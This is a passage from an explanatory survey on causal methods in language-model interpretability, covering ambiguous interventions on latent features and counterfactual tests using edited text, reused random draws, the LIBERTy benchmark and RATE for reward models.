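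Liu and Chen call the Qwen cases candidates because, without a planted pathway, there is no known answer to compare them with. Clamping one neuron can also change how later components compensate, so HPC may overstate how much a patch depends on unusual activity. Liu and Chen estimated the natural ranges from the same sentence templates they used for the patches, so a neuron that goes out of range on those templates may reach the same value on other text. The pathway would then be unusual for the task but still part of how the model works.

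The low rates in the other models don't show that hidden pathways are rare, either. When Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to models with planted pathways, it caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes for the first three kinds of pathway, but at most 2.6% for the kind that keeps every neuron in range. Their test also clamps only MLP neurons at the final token, so it could miss pathways that work through attention or at other positions. Since they chose how many pathways to plant and how strongly each affects the output, the benchmark can measure how well a test detects pathways, but not how often training produces them.

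## When setting a latent variable has no single meaning

A researcher who checks a patch for hidden pathways already knows which change she meant to make. With latent variables, the intended change is often unclear, because many different changes to an activation can raise the same feature by 1 and these can have different effects on the output. Philosophers and epidemiologists debated this problem with examples such as cholesterol and obesity years before anyone patched a language model.

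### Total cholesterol and obesity

*Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) uses the example of total cholesterol, which is the sum of LDL and HDL cholesterol. In the example, LDL causes heart disease and HDL prevents it. Each can be low or high, and the total is medium when exactly one of them is high.

| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of people | Risk of heart disease |
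|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 80% |
| High | High | High | 8% | 30% |

Across the whole population, the risk is about 48%. If a doctor sets a patient's total to medium, the risk becomes 10% or 80%, depending on which kind is high. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous because the variable's value doesn't determine the values of the underlying causes. A randomised trial wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would measure the effect of only one drug or diet. Doctors couldn't tell from the results that another drug could produce the same total and the opposite effect.

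Whether the intervention is ambiguous depends on the outcome. In a second version of the example, the risk of heart disease (10%, 30% or 80%) depends only on the total, so how the doctor reaches a medium total no longer matters. It still matters for another disease in the example, which depends only on HDL. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, concludes that an intervention is well defined only relative to a particular effect.

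Data can sometimes distinguish the two versions. That other disease affects 90% of people with high HDL and 20% of those with low HDL. In the first version, among people with medium total cholesterol, 36% of those with the other disease also have heart disease, compared with 77% of those without it, so the total can't be all that matters. In the second version, both figures are 30%.

Obesity raises a similar question. In their textbook, Hernán and Robins (2024), in *Causal Inference*, imagine a man called Zeus who gains 20 kg between the ages of 35 and 40. If he gains it by exercising less, he has a fatal heart attack at 49. If he gains it by eating more, he doesn't. This breaks the consistency condition, which links what we observe to what would happen under an intervention:

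Yᵃ = Y for every individual with A = a

Here A is the treatment a person received, Y is the outcome, and Yᵃ is the outcome that person would have under treatment a. If a is "gain 20 kg", Zeus has two different values of Yᵃ, so the left-hand side of the equation is not well defined. This is why Hernán says "what is the effect of obesity on mortality?" isn't a good scientific question. Describing the treatment in more detail helps, but no description is complete. For example, nobody specifies whether a runner should go clockwise or anticlockwise around a park, because experts agree that the direction doesn't matter, though they could be wrong.

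Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, rejects this conclusion. He takes do(obesity = x) to mean a hypothetical, minimal change that sets obesity to x and leaves everything else alone, whatever diets or exercise would do in practice. It makes sense to ask how tyre pressure affects the ride, even though nobody can change the pressure without changing the volume, temperature or amount of gas. On this account, consistency is a theorem about counterfactuals, and it only seems to fail when people confuse a state with the means of bringing it about. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* adds that if states needed a specified intervention to count as causes, high blood pressure couldn't be a cause of anything.

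Pearl's argument deals with the side effects of diets and exercise, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity of total cholesterol, and Pearl doesn't suggest that it would. Pearl accepts that body mass index is a coarse proxy, that a proper description of obesity would list many factors, and that a partly specified action such as "paint the wall red or blue" has a range of effects. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* gives the example that losing weight from the waist seems to have different consequences from losing it from the hips.

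In a neural network, a researcher can overwrite an activation directly, so the side effects of indirect means mostly disappear. The cholesterol problem remains.

### The same problem in two coordinates

Suppose a layer has two activations, h1 and h2, a researcher is interested in the feature z = h1 + h2, and the later layers compute

y = 3h1 − h2

She wants to know what happens to y when z rises by 1. The answer depends on what she holds fixed:

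| Held fixed | Change in (h1, h2) | Change in y |
|---|---|---|
| h1 − h2 | (½, ½) | +1 |
| h2 | (1, 0) | +3 |
| h1 | (0, 1) | −1 |

For any number c, adding (1 + c, −c) raises z by 1 and changes y by 3 + 4c, so raising z by 1 can change y by any amount. *Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) describes the same freedom for averages, since there are infinitely many ways to raise an average by changing its components.

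With z = h1 + h2 and d = h1 − h2, the network's output, 3h1 − h2, can be written as z + 2d, 3z − 4h2 or 4h1 − z. The coefficient of z is 1, 3 or −1, depending on whether d, h2 or h1 is held fixed, so its interventional attribution changes even though the network is fully known. A feature direction therefore defines an intervention only when the researcher also specifies which other coordinates are held fixed.

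Whether an intervention changes one variable or several can depend on the coordinates used to describe the system. In *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, Spirtes describes two particles first by their positions, P1 and P2, and then by C = 2P1 + P2 and D = P1 + 2P2. If the positions are 2 and 3, then C is 7 and D is 8. Moving the first particle to 0 while the second stays at 3 changes C to 3 and D to 6, so an intervention on P1 alone is an intervention on both C and D. Lowering C to 4 while D stays at 8 moves the particles to 0 and 4, so an intervention on C alone is an intervention on both positions.

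The particles are in different places, which is a good reason to prefer the positions. Spirtes points out that this reason is often missing in psychology, biology and economics. Inflation and national income, for example, aren't located in separate regions. The neurons in a layer are at least separate units, but a model may spread a concept over thousands of them.

Researchers usually accept their method's default for what to hold fixed. A one-dimensional patch in distributed alignment search moves the activation along the feature direction and holds everything perpendicular to it fixed, which corresponds to the first row of the table. But which directions are perpendicular depends on the units. If we multiply h2 by 10 and divide the next layer's weight on it by 10, the network computes the same function. Raising z by 1 along its direction in the new coordinates, however, adds 0.99 to h1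 and only 0.01 to the original h2, so y rises by about 2.96 instead of 1. By contrast, steering with a sparse autoencoder feature moves the activation along the feature's decoder direction, which amounts to holding the strengths of the other features in the dictionary fixed.

Requiring a feature to have the same effect however someone changes it, as in the second cholesterol example, is too strict. If the output is a weighted sum of the activations, the only feature direction that meets this requirement is the one formed by the output's weights, here (3, −1). For any other direction, the activations can change in a way that alters the output but not the feature. Researchers who want to study more than one feature for a given output therefore have to say what else stays fixed.

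### Choices that remain

Even with h2 held fixed, "changing z" can mean several things. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) says that researchers should specify how they found the feature, which transformation they apply to the running model, and at which layers and token positions. The transformation alone makes a large difference. Here is the change in y for two prompts, one where z is 1 and one where it is 4:

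| Transformation | Prompt with z = 1 | Prompt with z = 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (set z to 0) | −3 | −12 | −7.5 |
| Clamp (set z to 5) | +12 | +3 | +7.5 |
| Add 2 | +6 | +6 | +6 |
| Swap the prompts' values | +9 | −9 | 0 |

Clamping has the larger effect on the first prompt, and zeroing on the second. A researcher who averaged the swaps would find no effect, although z matters equally in both prompts.

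The size of a change to a latent variable is often a matter of convention. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that language models adopt, scales steering strength to each feature's peak activation so that the text stays readable enough to judge. It therefore interprets the direction and consistency of the effects rather than how they grow with strength. It also finds that negative steering doesn't always have the opposite effect of positive steering. Some storytelling-related features bring out the model's usual assistant persona when steered negatively.

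The effect of setting a feature depends on which layers it is set at, because later layers can change a feature that is clamped at only one layer. Clamping it at every layer prevents this. Adding the same vector to the residual stream at ten layers adds it ten times, not counting how the layers respond. Steering may also set a feature that the earlier layers would never have produced on that prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends tracing how earlier features produce the feature as well as what the feature does later.

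*Training-Free Interventions* suggests comparing each intervention with one of the same size in a random direction, and testing the feature on paraphrases and on matched statements with reversed labels. The comparison helps check whether an effect comes from general disruption, and the tests help check whether the feature tracks wording. Neither can show which row of the earlier table counts as "raising z".

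### Features that can't change alone

So far, the researcher could change z while holding something else fixed, but some variables don't allow even that. Janzing and Garrido Mejia consider the hours a person spends on work, exercise, sleep and everything else, which have to add up to 24. An extra hour of exercise must replace an hour of something else, so nobody can isolate its effect on health. If the hour comes out of work, it is also unclear why the change should count as an intervention on exercise instead of work. The person's intention may not settle this, because people don't always understand their own motives.

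Attention weights in language models have the same constraint. They determine how much a token takes from each token it attends to, and they add up to 1. Suppose three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and carry the values 1, 4 and −2, which gives a weighted sum of 1.3. A researcher raises the first weight to 0.7. If she takes the extra 0.2 from the second token, the sum falls to 0.7. If she takes it from the third, the sum rises to 1.9, and if she shrinks both in proportion, it falls to 1.18. Attending more to the first token can therefore raise or lower the sum, depending on how she reduces the other weights.

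Circular features cause a related difficulty. If a model represents the day of the week as a point on a circle of radius 1, and the current point is (0, 1), then setting the first coordinate to 0.8 means either leaving the circle or changing the second coordinate to 0.6 or −0.6. Leaving the circle produces an activation outside the model's natural range.

Other features could change separately but never do so in the data. Hernán and Robins describe a requirement in medicine called positivity, under which every treatment being compared must occur in every relevant group of patients. If doctors give a transplant to every patient in critical condition, their records can't show how such patients would do without one. Similarly, if every formal text in a researcher's dataset is also polite, the average difference between its formal and informal texts mixes formality with politeness. She can steer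 with the resulting vector, but she can't tell whether she has made the model more formal, more polite or both. Unlike many causal assumptions, positivity is sometimes easy to check. Here, she can count the formal texts that are rude.

In the extreme case, one variable is an exact copy of another, as the reading of a perfect thermometer is of the temperature. Janzing and Garrido Mejia note that people hardly distinguish the two in ordinary speech, and that the distinction matters only if some action can make them differ, such as warming the thermometer with a hand.

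Partial overlap is more common. If two feature directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6, moving one unit along the first also moves the activation 0.6 units along the second. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) proves a bound on how far a model's output after such an intervention can be from the output that the true latent variables would give. The part of the bound that depends on the intervention is small when the feature directions are almost perpendicular. This is a good reason to train dictionaries with nearly perpendicular features, but it doesn't determine which set of features to use, since rotating the whole set gives another that is just as close to perpendicular.

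### Network changes that the algorithm has no name for

Several low-level changes could set total cholesterol, a high-level variable, to medium. Conversely, a low-level change may not correspond to any single setting of the total. For example, a drug that raises HDL without changing LDL makes the total medium or high, depending on the patient's LDL.

The same mismatch between a network and an algorithm arises in causal abstraction, the theory behind distributed alignment search. In the definition that Sutter and colleagues use, a change to the network counts as setting a variable of the algorithm only if the two allow exactly the same set of algorithm states. Otherwise the translation is undefined, and the theory makes no prediction about what the network should do.

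In practice, researchers test an even narrower range of changes. They patch in values that the network produces on some other input or after another patch of this kind. A high interchange intervention accuracy is therefore evidence about swaps, but little evidence about adding five times a steering vector. The algorithm has no operation that matches that addition, because its variable "a = b" can only be true or false.

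### Defining interventions by actions

One remedy is to stop talking about setting latent variables and to talk only about actions that somebody can carry out. Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, regard direct interventions on latent variables as "inherently ill-defined". In their model, an action A affects latent variables Z, which produce both the observed data X and an outcome Y:

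Z = MA + V, X = g(Z), Y = ℓ(Z) + U

V and U are noise. They may be related to each other, but not to A. The aim is to predict the average outcome for an action outside the range in the training data, such as a higher dose of a drug. Since A affects Y only through Z, this is

E[Y | do(A = a)] = E[ℓ(Ma + V)]

The method estimates the right-hand side in four steps:

1. Train an autoencoder on X, with a constraint that makes the average encoding a linear function of A.
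2. Regress the encoding on A. The slope estimates M, and what is left over estimates V.
3. Regress Y on the encoding and V together, which separates the effect of Z from the confounding between V and U.
4. Average the estimated ℓ(Ma + V) over V for the new action.

The encoder recovers Z only up to an invertible linear mixing and a shift, but that is enough to predict the average outcome of an action. Suppose Z = 2A + V and Y = Z², where V is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. When A is set to a, the average outcome is 4a² + 1. An encoder that recovers W = 3Z + 5 instead gives the same answer for every action, because Y = ((W − 5)/3)². Likewise, in the two-coordinate example, there would be no need to choose between holding h2 fixed and holding h1 − h2 fixed, because the action determines how both activations move.

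The method assumes that actions affect the latents linearly, that there are at least as many action variables as latents, that the latents determine the data without noise, and that V can take any value. Extrapolation depends on the last assumption, which is demanding. If the training actions in the example run from 0 to 1, predicting the outcome at a = 4 requires knowing ℓ around Z = 8. The training data include such a value only when V is at least 6, about once in a billion cases. Saengkyongam and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data.

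Janzing and Garrido Mejia compare this kind of approach to studying a sealed box only through its knobs. They say it avoids hard conceptual problems but provides no causal understanding of what happens inside. An engineer may only need to know that adding a particular vector at layer 12 makes the model refuse more often, but that finding doesn't support the claim that the model refuses because it recognises harm.

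The phenomenological causality proposal keeps causal relations between the variables but defines them through a list of elementary actions. X causes Y if every elementary action either changes X and preserves the relationship between X and Y, or leaves X alone and changes that relationship.

They illustrate this with an urn of red and blue balls. A player can exchange a red ball for a blue one or the reverse, and can add or remove a red ball. An exchange changes the number of blue balls but preserves the relationship "blue plus red equals the total". Adding a red ball changes that relationship but not the number of blue balls. By the definition, the number of blue balls causes the number of red ones. If the player could add and remove blue balls instead of red ones, the causal direction would reverse, even though an exchange would be the same physical act.

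This avoids the circularity of the usual definition, which says that an intervention on X affects only X and its effects, and so requires knowing the causal graph in advance. But it also makes whether an action counts as an intervention on a variable depend on which other actions are on the list. Janzing and Garrido Mejia admit that this may be worrisome but see no way to avoid it when nobody can settle the question by inspecting the hardware.

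It is hard to list the elementary interventions on a neural network. Overwriting one neuron and adding a vector to a thousand neurons each take one line of code, so neither is obviously more elementary. Prompt edits are a more natural choice for studying how the model behaves in use, but most change many features at once.

### Can people or theorems fix the variables?

Some interpretability researchers conclude that the choice of variables is subjective. They argue that causal inference begins once somebody has defined the variables, and that no formal method can check whether the definitions capture what people mean. They propose describing each variable in ordinary language, having a language model judge whether a text fits the description, asking people to check a sample of its judgements, and publishing this procedure with the code. "Helpful" and "helpful without creating legal risk for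 the company" would then be different variables, and a critic who disliked either definition could inspect the examples and suggest a better one.

The proposal assumes that people mostly agree about the examples and that the language model applies the description consistently. It would prevent many arguments about words such as "truthfulness". But a definition of helpful text doesn't determine which change to make to an activation. Two steering vectors might make a model's replies equally helpful by the agreed standard but differ in everything the standard leaves out.

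The opposing view is that better assumptions and richer data can determine the variables well enough. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Moran and Aragam (2026) agree that observational data alone do not determine the latents. They propose restricting the model or collecting data from different environments until the remaining ambiguities are harmless. Ideally, a user could then change the latent variable for an image's style without changing its content. If a theorem identifies all the latents up to order and scale, "hold the rest fixed" has a definite meaning. In the two-coordinate example, the answer is 3 when the latents are z and h2.

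How much a unique solution tells us about the latents depends on the assumption that makes it unique. One classical restriction in factor analysis lets the first observed variable depend only on the first latent, the second only on the first two, and so on. For the two lamps and two sensors from the discussion of latent causal variables, this restriction gives a unique solution in which the first latent is the first sensor's reading, rescaled. The first latent is therefore not the brightness of a lamp, and it becomes the second sensor's reading if the sensors, whose order is arbitrary, are listed the other way round.

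Other assumptions have more to do with the system. Moran and Aragam describe anchor features, which are observed variables that each depend on a single latent. If every latent has at least two anchors, a researcher can find them from correlations in the data without knowing beforehand which variables they are. In the lamp example, this condition would mean two sensors are shielded from the second lamp and two from the first, which somebody could check by looking at the equipment.

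Sceptics can rightly reply that choosing a family of models is also a subjective decision, made before anyone sees the data, but researchers can correct some of these decisions later. In the lamp example, the change to one lamp's power supply was evidence against the rotated variables. Treating the lamps as the variables is justified because somebody acted on one of them separately, so identification from interventions has more in common with the action-based definitions than the dispute suggests. For a concept such as harmfulness in a language model, the equivalent evidence would be a set of changes that alter the model's judgement of harm and little else, and researchers would still need an independent way to recognise those changes.

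## Counterfactual tests with edited text and repeated runs

Even when researchers agree on which change to make, they may not be able to infer from its average effect what it would have done in a particular case. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) illustrates this with Pearl's example of a game in which a player guesses the result of a fair coin toss. The player wins the first version by guessing correctly, and the second whenever the coin lands heads. In each version, the player has a one-half chance of winning whatever the guess, so changing the guess has no average effect. But a player who has just won the first version would have lost by guessing differently, while a player who has just won the second would still have won.

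Emadi (2026), in *The Causal Description Gap*, uses the same idea with binary variables. Let U be a fair coin, and let somebody set X to 0 or 1. In Model 1, Y = X xor U, which is 1 when exactly one of X and U is 1. In Model 2, Y = U. These are the values of Y:

| Coin | Model 1, X = 0 | Model 1, X = 1 | Model 2, X = 0 | Model 2, X = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| U = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

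Every column has one 0 and one 1, so Y is 1 half of the time in both models, whatever the value of X. No experiment that tosses a new coin each time can distinguish the models. Yet for any given toss, changing X always changes Y in Model 1 and never does in Model 2. With 20 separate pairs of X and Y, each following either model, over a million combinations would give the same probabilities under every intervention.

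The interventional attribution of X is zero in both models, because setting X doesn't change the expected value of Y. *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025) proposes Shapley values that hold the noise fixed. Suppose X is also a fair coin, and we observe X = 1 and Y = 1. In Model 1, U must be 0, so Y would have been 0 if X had been 0. Replacing X with a random value would lower Y by ½ on average, so X gets a score of ½. In Model 2, X gets a score of 0. Analysts usually can't observe the noise, and in one of the paper's experiments, interventional data gave only a range for each score.

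Average effects can still limit the range of possible values for the share of replies that change. Suppose a steering vector raises the share of sampled replies that refuse a request from 30% to 90%. Between 60% and 80% of the replies must then change. The upper limit is 80% because at least 20% must be refusals both with and without steering. In the coin example, both rates are 50%, so the share that changes could be anything from 0% to 100%.

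### Rerunning a model with the same random draws

Rerunning a prompt with one activation changed gives the exact counterfactual output only if any random draws stay the same. Otherwise, the two outputs may differ by chance.

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, imagine a model that writes that its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. To find out how the text would have continued after "purple", a researcher can swap in that word and let the model generate the rest. But the new random draws might have changed the continuation even if "blue" had stayed. Reusing the random seed doesn't solve this, because the edited text is now part of the input and the first draw applies to a later token than before. Chatzi and colleagues instead store the state of the random number generator at each token and reuse it at the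 same position.

They also have to specify how the sampler turns random draws into a token. Their choice is the Gumbel-max rule:

chosen token = the token t with the largest value of log p_t + u_t

Here p_t is the token's probability and u_t is a separate random draw for each token. The draws come from the Gumbel distribution, which makes each token win with exactly its own probability. Other rules can produce the same probabilities but different counterfactuals. Suppose an intervention changes the probabilities of three tokens as follows:

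| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.4 |

If the original token was B, the Gumbel-max rule must choose B again, because the scores of B and C rise by the same amount and the score of A falls. Another sampler might draw one number between 0 and 1, choosing A below 0.4, B from 0.4 to 0.7, and C above that. If the number is 0.65, this sampler originally chooses B, but it chooses C after the intervention moves the cutoffs to 0.2 and 0.6.

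Chatzi and colleagues prefer the Gumbel-max rule because another token can replace the original only if its probability has risen relative to the original token's. This keeps the counterfactual text close to the original, though the guarantee can fail if the sampler considers only the most likely tokens. A researcher who generates the text herself can look up which rule her software uses, but if nobody saved the random draws, she has to assume a rule and infer them.

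Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, show how to do this under the Gumbel-max rule. For each token in an existing text:

1. Draw a score for the observed token from the distribution of winning scores.
2. Draw a score for every other token, keeping it below the winning score.
3. Subtract each token's logit from its score. What remains is the random draw.

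They then use these draws to generate a new text from an edited model. To look for side effects, they applied this method to 500 continuations of unrelated Wikipedia sentences for each edited model. One edit was meant to make GPT2-XL place the Louvre in Rome, and another to make it place koalas in New Zealand. These two edits had the smallest side effects of the interventions tested, but still changed the unrelated texts by about 10% to 15%, measured by edit distance. The other interventions were instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions, and two kinds of steering.

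Edit distance measures how far an edit's effects spread. It can be large even if the edit changes the probabilities only slightly, because one different token changes the input for every later token.

Ravfogel and colleagues also took 75 sentences in which the original model had placed the Louvre in Paris. With the edited model and the inferred draws, 54.6% of the counterfactual versions placed it in Rome and 45.4% still placed it in Paris. The 45.4% differs from the edited model's ordinary error rate because the draws come from cases where the original model chose Paris. If Paris and Rome were the only options and the edit lowered the probability of Paris from 80% to 20%, 25% of the original Paris sentences would still place the Louvre in Paris, rather than 20%.

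### Counterfactuals about concepts

Joshi and colleagues call counterfactual claims about language models "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". Like their objection to activation patching, this applies to claims about concepts but is too strong for claims about a particular activation.

Suppose somebody asks whether a model would have rejected a job applicant if she had been a man. Changing the name and pronouns in her CV answers one version of the question. Another version also considers that a man might have had a different education and career, and described them differently. Answering that version requires a separate model of how gender affects the text, or examples in which somebody knows what changed and what stayed the same.

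*CEBaB* (2022) provides such examples for restaurant reviews. Human editors changed one of four concepts (food, service, ambiance or noise) in each review, such as by making a positive comment about the service negative. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) counts 24 possible changes, since each concept has three values and can change from any one to any other.

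The effect of a concept on a classifier f is then

effect = f(edited text) − f(original text)

where f gives a probability for each class. An attribution method has to predict this effect without seeing the edited text. Suppose an edit lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.9 to 0.6 and raises "negative" from 0.1 to 0.4. The effect is (−0.3, +0.3). If a method predicts (−0.2, +0.2), it has the right direction but underestimates the size by a third.

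A simple baseline did best on *CEBaB*. In place of the edited review, it used a real one that had the desired concept values, and compared the classifier's output for that review with its output for the original. Only two other methods achieved the best result on any measure, one of them the concept-erasure method INLP. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) uses a similar baseline that draws a training review with matching concept labels. The *CEBaB* results were poor for more elaborate explanation methods, but the human edits were themselves approximations, because an editor who makes the service sound worse can't know what else the diner would have written if it had been worse.

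### Counterfactuals from a known process

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, avoid this problem by creating the texts from a causal model they have specified. Their three datasets contain interviews with nurses about workplace violence, descriptions of symptoms, and personal statements by job applicants. Each causal model has at least eight concepts. To create a text and its counterfactual, they:

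1. Draw the concept values from equations with random noise, and choose a persona and a narrative template at random.
2. Have GPT-4o write a text from these, always choosing its most likely next token.
3. Change one concept, keep all the noise fixed and recalculate every concept that depends on it.
4. Have GPT-4o write a new text with the same persona and template.

The persona and template are part of the noise, so the two texts in each pair tell similar stories about similar people. Toker and colleagues avoid random sampling because they could not hold its noise fixed. Researchers who control a model's sampler could remove this restriction by saving the random draws, as Chatzi and colleagues do. Either way, changing one concept may lead the writing model to change unrelated wording, and the benchmark counts the effect of that wording as part of the concept's effect.

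The team tested explanations of five models using 3,247 pairs of texts. The error score averages three measures of the distance between the predicted and actual effects, so 0 is perfect. The order score measures how often the method correctly predicts which of two concept changes to the same text has the larger effect on each class probability. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would give about 0.5, ignoring ties.

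| Method | How it estimates the effect | Error | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT Match | Finds a similar text using a model fine-tuned for the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| ConVecs | Finds a text with similar predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Approx | Finds a text with the same predicted concepts | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| ST Match | Finds a similar text using general sentence embeddings | 0.49 | 0.65 |
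| PT Match | Finds a similar text using a model not fine-tuned for the task | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| CF Gen | Has a language model edit the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE | Erases the concept from activations (disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Language-model edits had beaten matching on *CEBaB*, but on LIBERTy they ranked effects no better than chance. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating human edits, which was enough when human edits were the standard. In LIBERTy, an edit has to reproduce what the causal model would have generated, including changes to other concepts. Matching has an advantage because it finds texts that the causal model did generate.

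FT Match finds similar texts with a fine-tuned encoder, a model that turns text into a vector, so it probably also benefits from resembling some of the models it explains. Its error was 0.16 when explaining DeBERTa, another fine-tuned encoder, but 0.48 when explaining GPT-4o.

LIBERTy can also measure how strongly a model responds to each concept. Toker and colleagues report that GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, used without fine-tuning, were less sensitive to demographic concepts, and suggest that safety training caused this. For job applications, GPT-4o's sensitivity to age was 0.355, while the true effect in the causal model was 0.913. But without training on LIBERTy's data, the models would not be expected to reproduce its artificial relationships. GPT-4o also had the highest sensitivity to race of all five models on the violence data, at 0.724 compared with a true effect of 0.484.

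A model could show high sensitivity to gender in these results even if it ignored every mention of gender. In the job application data, gender affects an applicant's quality only through other concepts, such as education and work experience, and those concepts can change when Toker and colleagues change the gender. An auditor checking for direct discrimination would need pairs in which education and experience stay the same.

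### Rewriting a text twice

Researchers studying existing texts don't have a causal model that generated them. They can ask a language model to change only one attribute, but it often makes other changes too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) tries to cancel the effects of these other changes by rewriting each text twice. The paper studies reward models, which score a language model's responses and help to train it.

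Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a reward model prefers positive movie reviews. Comparing its average scores for positive and negative reviews could mislead her if the negative ones have more typos. Rewriting each negative review as a positive one doesn't solve the problem, because the rewriting model, GPT-4o, usually corrects typos as well. Reber and colleagues therefore have GPT-4o turn the positive rewrite back into a negative review, and compare the two rewrites, both of which should be free of typos.

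Let R be the reward, and let Re(y, w) be a rewrite of response y that sets the attribute to w, where 1 means present and 0 means absent. For each response, the estimated effect is

If the attribute is present: R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

If it is absent: R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

RATE averages these differences over all the responses. To see when the errors cancel, write the reward as A(w) + B(e), where e stands for everything that rewriting may change by accident. A may also depend on the prompt and on features that rewriting never changes. For a response with the attribute, the three versions have these rewards:

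| Version | Reward |
|---|---|
| Original | A(1) + B(e₀) |
| Rewritten once | A(0) + B(e₁) |
| Rewritten twice | A(1) + B(e₂) |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives A(1) − A(0) plus an error of B(e₀) − B(e₁). Comparing the two rewrites instead gives an error of B(e₂) − B(e₁), which averages to zero if e₁ and e₂ have the same distribution. The method therefore assumes that the accidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the reward simply adds to the effect of the attribute.

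To test RATE, Reber and colleagues chose an attribute that shouldn't matter, whether a movie review starts with a vowel, and added typos only to the reviews that did. One such review had a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also removed the typos, and the new version scored −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote that version to start with a vowel again, the score was still −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2. RATE compares the two rewrites with each other, which correctly gives an effect of 0.

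As the team added more typos, the estimates from single rewrites and simple averages fell further below zero, while RATE's estimates stayed close to zero. This test suited RATE because GPT-4o corrects typos whichever way it rewrites a review. In a second test, the team varied how strongly length correlated with positive sentiment in a set of reviews, then estimated the effect of length on a sentiment classifier. The estimates from simple averages changed a lot, those from single rewrites changed slightly, and RATE's again stayed near zero.

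The choice of method also mattered for reward models that developers use in practice. Simple averages gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Developers had designed one of the models to correct another's apparent preference for long responses. By RATE's estimate, that preference was weaker than it had appeared, so the new model was a smaller improvement than it seemed. The new model may also have started to penalise complexity.

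RATE can fail when accidental changes depend on the direction of the rewrite. Suppose GPT-4o adds 20 words whenever it makes a response more helpful and removes 20 when it makes one less helpful, and the reward model gives 0.01 points per word. RATE would then overstate the effect of helpfulness by 0.2 points, unless the researcher counts the extra words as part of being helpful. Reber and colleagues suggest checking whether a second rewrite restores the original rewards. That check would miss this error, because the second rewrite reverses the change in length and so restores the rewards.

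The additivity assumption can also fail. If a reward model responds to a review's sentiment only when the spelling is good, RATE will measure the effect of sentiment on corrected reviews and overstate it for the originals. Reber and colleagues say their assumptions are sufficient for the method to work, but they don't claim that every rewrite meets them, and they say that judging the quality of rewrites is ultimately subjective. None of the methods tested on LIBERTy rewrites a text twice, so the benchmark could provide a harder test of RATE.

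Because RATE estimates an average, it can also hide opposite effects, as in the coin game. If a reward model adds a point for length on half of the prompts and subtracts one on the other half, the average effect is zero. The difference for a single response doesn't reliably show the effect on that response, because it includes rewriting errors. A researcher could find the individual effect by rewriting the same response many times and averaging the results, if both assumptions hold for that response.
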